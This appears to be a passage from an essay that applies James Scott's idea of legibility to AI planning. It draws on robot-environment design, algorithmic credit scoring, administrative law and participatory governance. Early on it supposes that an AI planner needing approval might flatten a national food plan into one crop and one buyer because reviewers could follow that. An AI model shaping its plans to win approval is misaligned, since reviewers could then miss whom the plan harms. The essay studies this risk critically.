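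That result supports limiting what an agent can do, and requiring a plan to be readable is a different kind of limit. One way to constrain the agent in the proof is to keep its behaviour close to a starting point, but a plan can be easy to read and still be very far from anything people have tried. For example, Tanzania's ruling party decided in one sentence that every peasant should live in a village within three years.

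### Reshaping the world to fit the plan

The case for the third premise is stronger than it may seem, because a planner can make its plans simpler by simplifying the world. Jacob Levy, a political theorist who contributed to the discussion of Scott's essay, points out that when Scott's planners lack information, they reshape society, and sometimes break it, until they know enough to administer it. German foresters replaced mixed woods with spruce plantations partly because they could describe the plantations in their tables. An AI planner that needed approval for a national food plan might likewise propose one crop, one size of farm and one buyer, because reviewers could follow that plan but not one suited to ten thousand different valleys.

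Robotics researchers have studied a harmless version of this. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) describe a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to take the short way between two tables, but it can't fit through the gap and goes around. The designer therefore changes the room, putting two barriers across the short way so that the long one looks like the obvious route.

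The designer in this method tries to keep three things low: how surprising the robot's behaviour is, the cost of the barriers, and the cost of the robot's route. If the route's cost were left out, the best design would be to enclose the robot completely, because a robot that can't move can't behave surprisingly. But the calculation has no separate term for the customers who now have to walk around the barriers. Unless the designer counts their extra walking as part of the barriers' cost, the calculation leaves it out, just as the forest tables left out the villagers' fodder and firewood.

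People can learn to read an unfamiliar plan, so it is sometimes better to leave the place it applies to unchanged. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that people become less surprised as they see the same behaviour again. Suppose, with invented figures, that adding the barriers to the room costs 10 units and the first odd trip without them causes confusion equivalent to 2 units. If the confusion never faded, the barriers would break even after five trips. If each trip caused 20% less confusion than the one before, the total over all future trips would be 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 units, and the barriers would never produce a net gain.

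When a plan to simplify the world is readable, reviewers can see the simplification and reject it. This protects only the reviewers and perhaps the people they care about. The officials who approved spruce plantations understood them very well and wanted the timber revenue. Brasília's jury understood Costa's plan and did not ask how many poor residents it would house.

### The planner nobody can read

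An AI planner that doesn't have to explain its plans might resemble Scott's high modernists more than a planner with readable plans would. It would be remote from the places it planned for and work from a model of them, and residents couldn't argue with it. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) calls the application of rules by AI "structurally high-modernist" because it replaces judgement in context with formal categories.

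In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and Fourcade apply Scott's critique to the algorithms that already sort people for lenders, employers and advertisers. They concede that machine learning discards less detail than a nineteenth-century registry did. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups and moves them between groups as their tastes change. But people can contest a category only if they know it exists. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, and anyone could see the boundary on a map. Credit scores replaced this practice with a number for each person, and some lenders' models now use weak signals such as how well someone keeps a phone charged. A person refused a loan this way can't easily find others refused for the same reason, let alone organise with them.

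By this reasoning, readable plans give the people affected a chance to object, which was missing in Scott's worst cases. French peasants could brick up their windows because they knew how the tax worked. But being able to see a category is not enough. Farrell and Fourcade note that the public noticed the failures of high modernism and that governments mostly ignored what it said.

People still have to be legible when the planner is unreadable. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay that applies Scott's ideas to computing, argues that software now produces legibility for other software, while the people nominally in charge can't read the result. People adapt to these machine readers as they did to tax inspectors. Amazon's drivers have hung phones in trees to fool the system, and a restaurant in New York named itself Thai Food Near Me to rank well in search engines. A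 society can therefore become thoroughly legible to a planner it can't read, which seems worse than either condition alone.

The two kinds of legibility are connected, but they still give power to opposite sides. A demand for readable plans can lead planners to simplify society itself when that is the easiest way to get a plan approved. The danger is greatest when the people who would have to live with the result are not among those who approve the plan.

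### Can AI make complexity easier to read?

Some recent writers think that AI will make the trade-off less severe. Officials simplified partly because they could only read so much. The small committee that set China's grain quotas could handle one number per district but not a letter from every village, whereas a language model could read all the letters.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) makes this argument about overseeing government. He uses "scrutability" to mean how well courts, legislators and the public can understand the state, the reverse of Scott's legibility. Modern agencies need expertise, which makes them hard to oversee. In response, the law has come to require records and reasons, which have piled up until they too are hard to understand. A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. Officials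 had to process 700,000 comments, and their statement of reasons, which was meant to be concise, ran to 200 pages. Caputo calls the accumulated delay, expense and defensive paperwork a scrutability tax.

In his view, the Supreme Court has been restoring oversight by moving decisions to bodies it finds easier to understand, such as the courts, Congress and the president, which leaves expert agencies less able to act. This resembles a requirement that government be comprehensible, and it has the same drawback. He would rather use AI to translate technical records and identify the assumptions behind a decision, so that overseers can understand a complicated agency without simplifying it. To guard against bad tools, agencies would document how they had tested each AI system, and courts would defer only to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

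The benefits of this proposal have not yet been measured. It would replace one dependence with another, since a judge who can't read the record would rely on a system that can. The judge could at least ask several systems to explain the same record and compare their accounts, which is harder to do with local guides in an unfamiliar town.

AI might also carry local detail to planners. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", an account that includes the context needed to interpret what it describes. Large organisations have relied on thin descriptions, mostly numbers, because only human analysts could write or digest thick ones. A music service can count a listener's clicks but can't tell whether the music accompanied work or a party. A hospital can report how long patients stayed but not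 whether they returned to the life they wanted. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models could produce and process thick descriptions on a large scale. They list several unsolved problems, including how to preserve context and keep conflicting interpretations from merging into one.

In Tanzania, such a system might have passed on farmers' warnings that a village site lacked water, if officials had been willing to listen. It would have been less useful in China in 1958, when provincial reports were detailed and vivid but false, and officials in Beijing could not have learned how much grain there was by reading more of them.

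Li doubts that AI can acquire all practical knowledge. He accepts that it can gradually learn what an engineer knows about the quirks of a particular computer system, which he compares to a pilot's knowledge of a harbour. But he thinks other knowledge is lost when someone tries to write it down. His example is a doctor planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive it should be. What the patient wants takes shape during the conversation, so it can't be recorded beforehand. Li expects this limit to remain however much the models improve. That is a strong prediction to base on social theory. Even if he is right about the doctor, many of the facts that ruined state plans were more like the pilot's knowledge, such as the distance from a Tanzanian farmer's new house to the old field, which was easy to put into words.

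A more basic obstacle is that institutions decide what goes into the record. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three public systems in the United States: a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania; a police surveillance programme in Detroit; and Oakland's rules on police surveillance technology. It describes a "legibility trap", in which agencies record public participation as attendance counts, coded comments and compliance reports, which cannot easily record the objection that a system should not exist. In Allegheny County, the important choices were made before any public engagement, and in Detroit, officials documented the whole participation process but changed nothing.

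Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to show different versions of the trap, so the study can't show how common it is. It does show a limit on what AI can recover. If an official has turned an hour of angry testimony into "concerns about privacy: 14", no later reader can reconstruct the testimony from that entry. But AI's ability to read comments with little effort removes one excuse for this practice, because an agency that no longer needs categories to get through its comments could keep every statement whole.

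A planner who only consulted people with local knowledge would still be free to ignore them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a more demanding lesson from Scott, that decisions about AI should belong to many centres rather than one, so that people with local knowledge can act on it instead of submitting it to a planner. In Pandey and Saxena's study, Oakland came closest to this, with one of the country's strongest laws on public participation in buying surveillance technology. But the law made an exception for "exigent circumstances", and the people who had campaigned for the law saw at once how the authorities could use the exception to avoid them.
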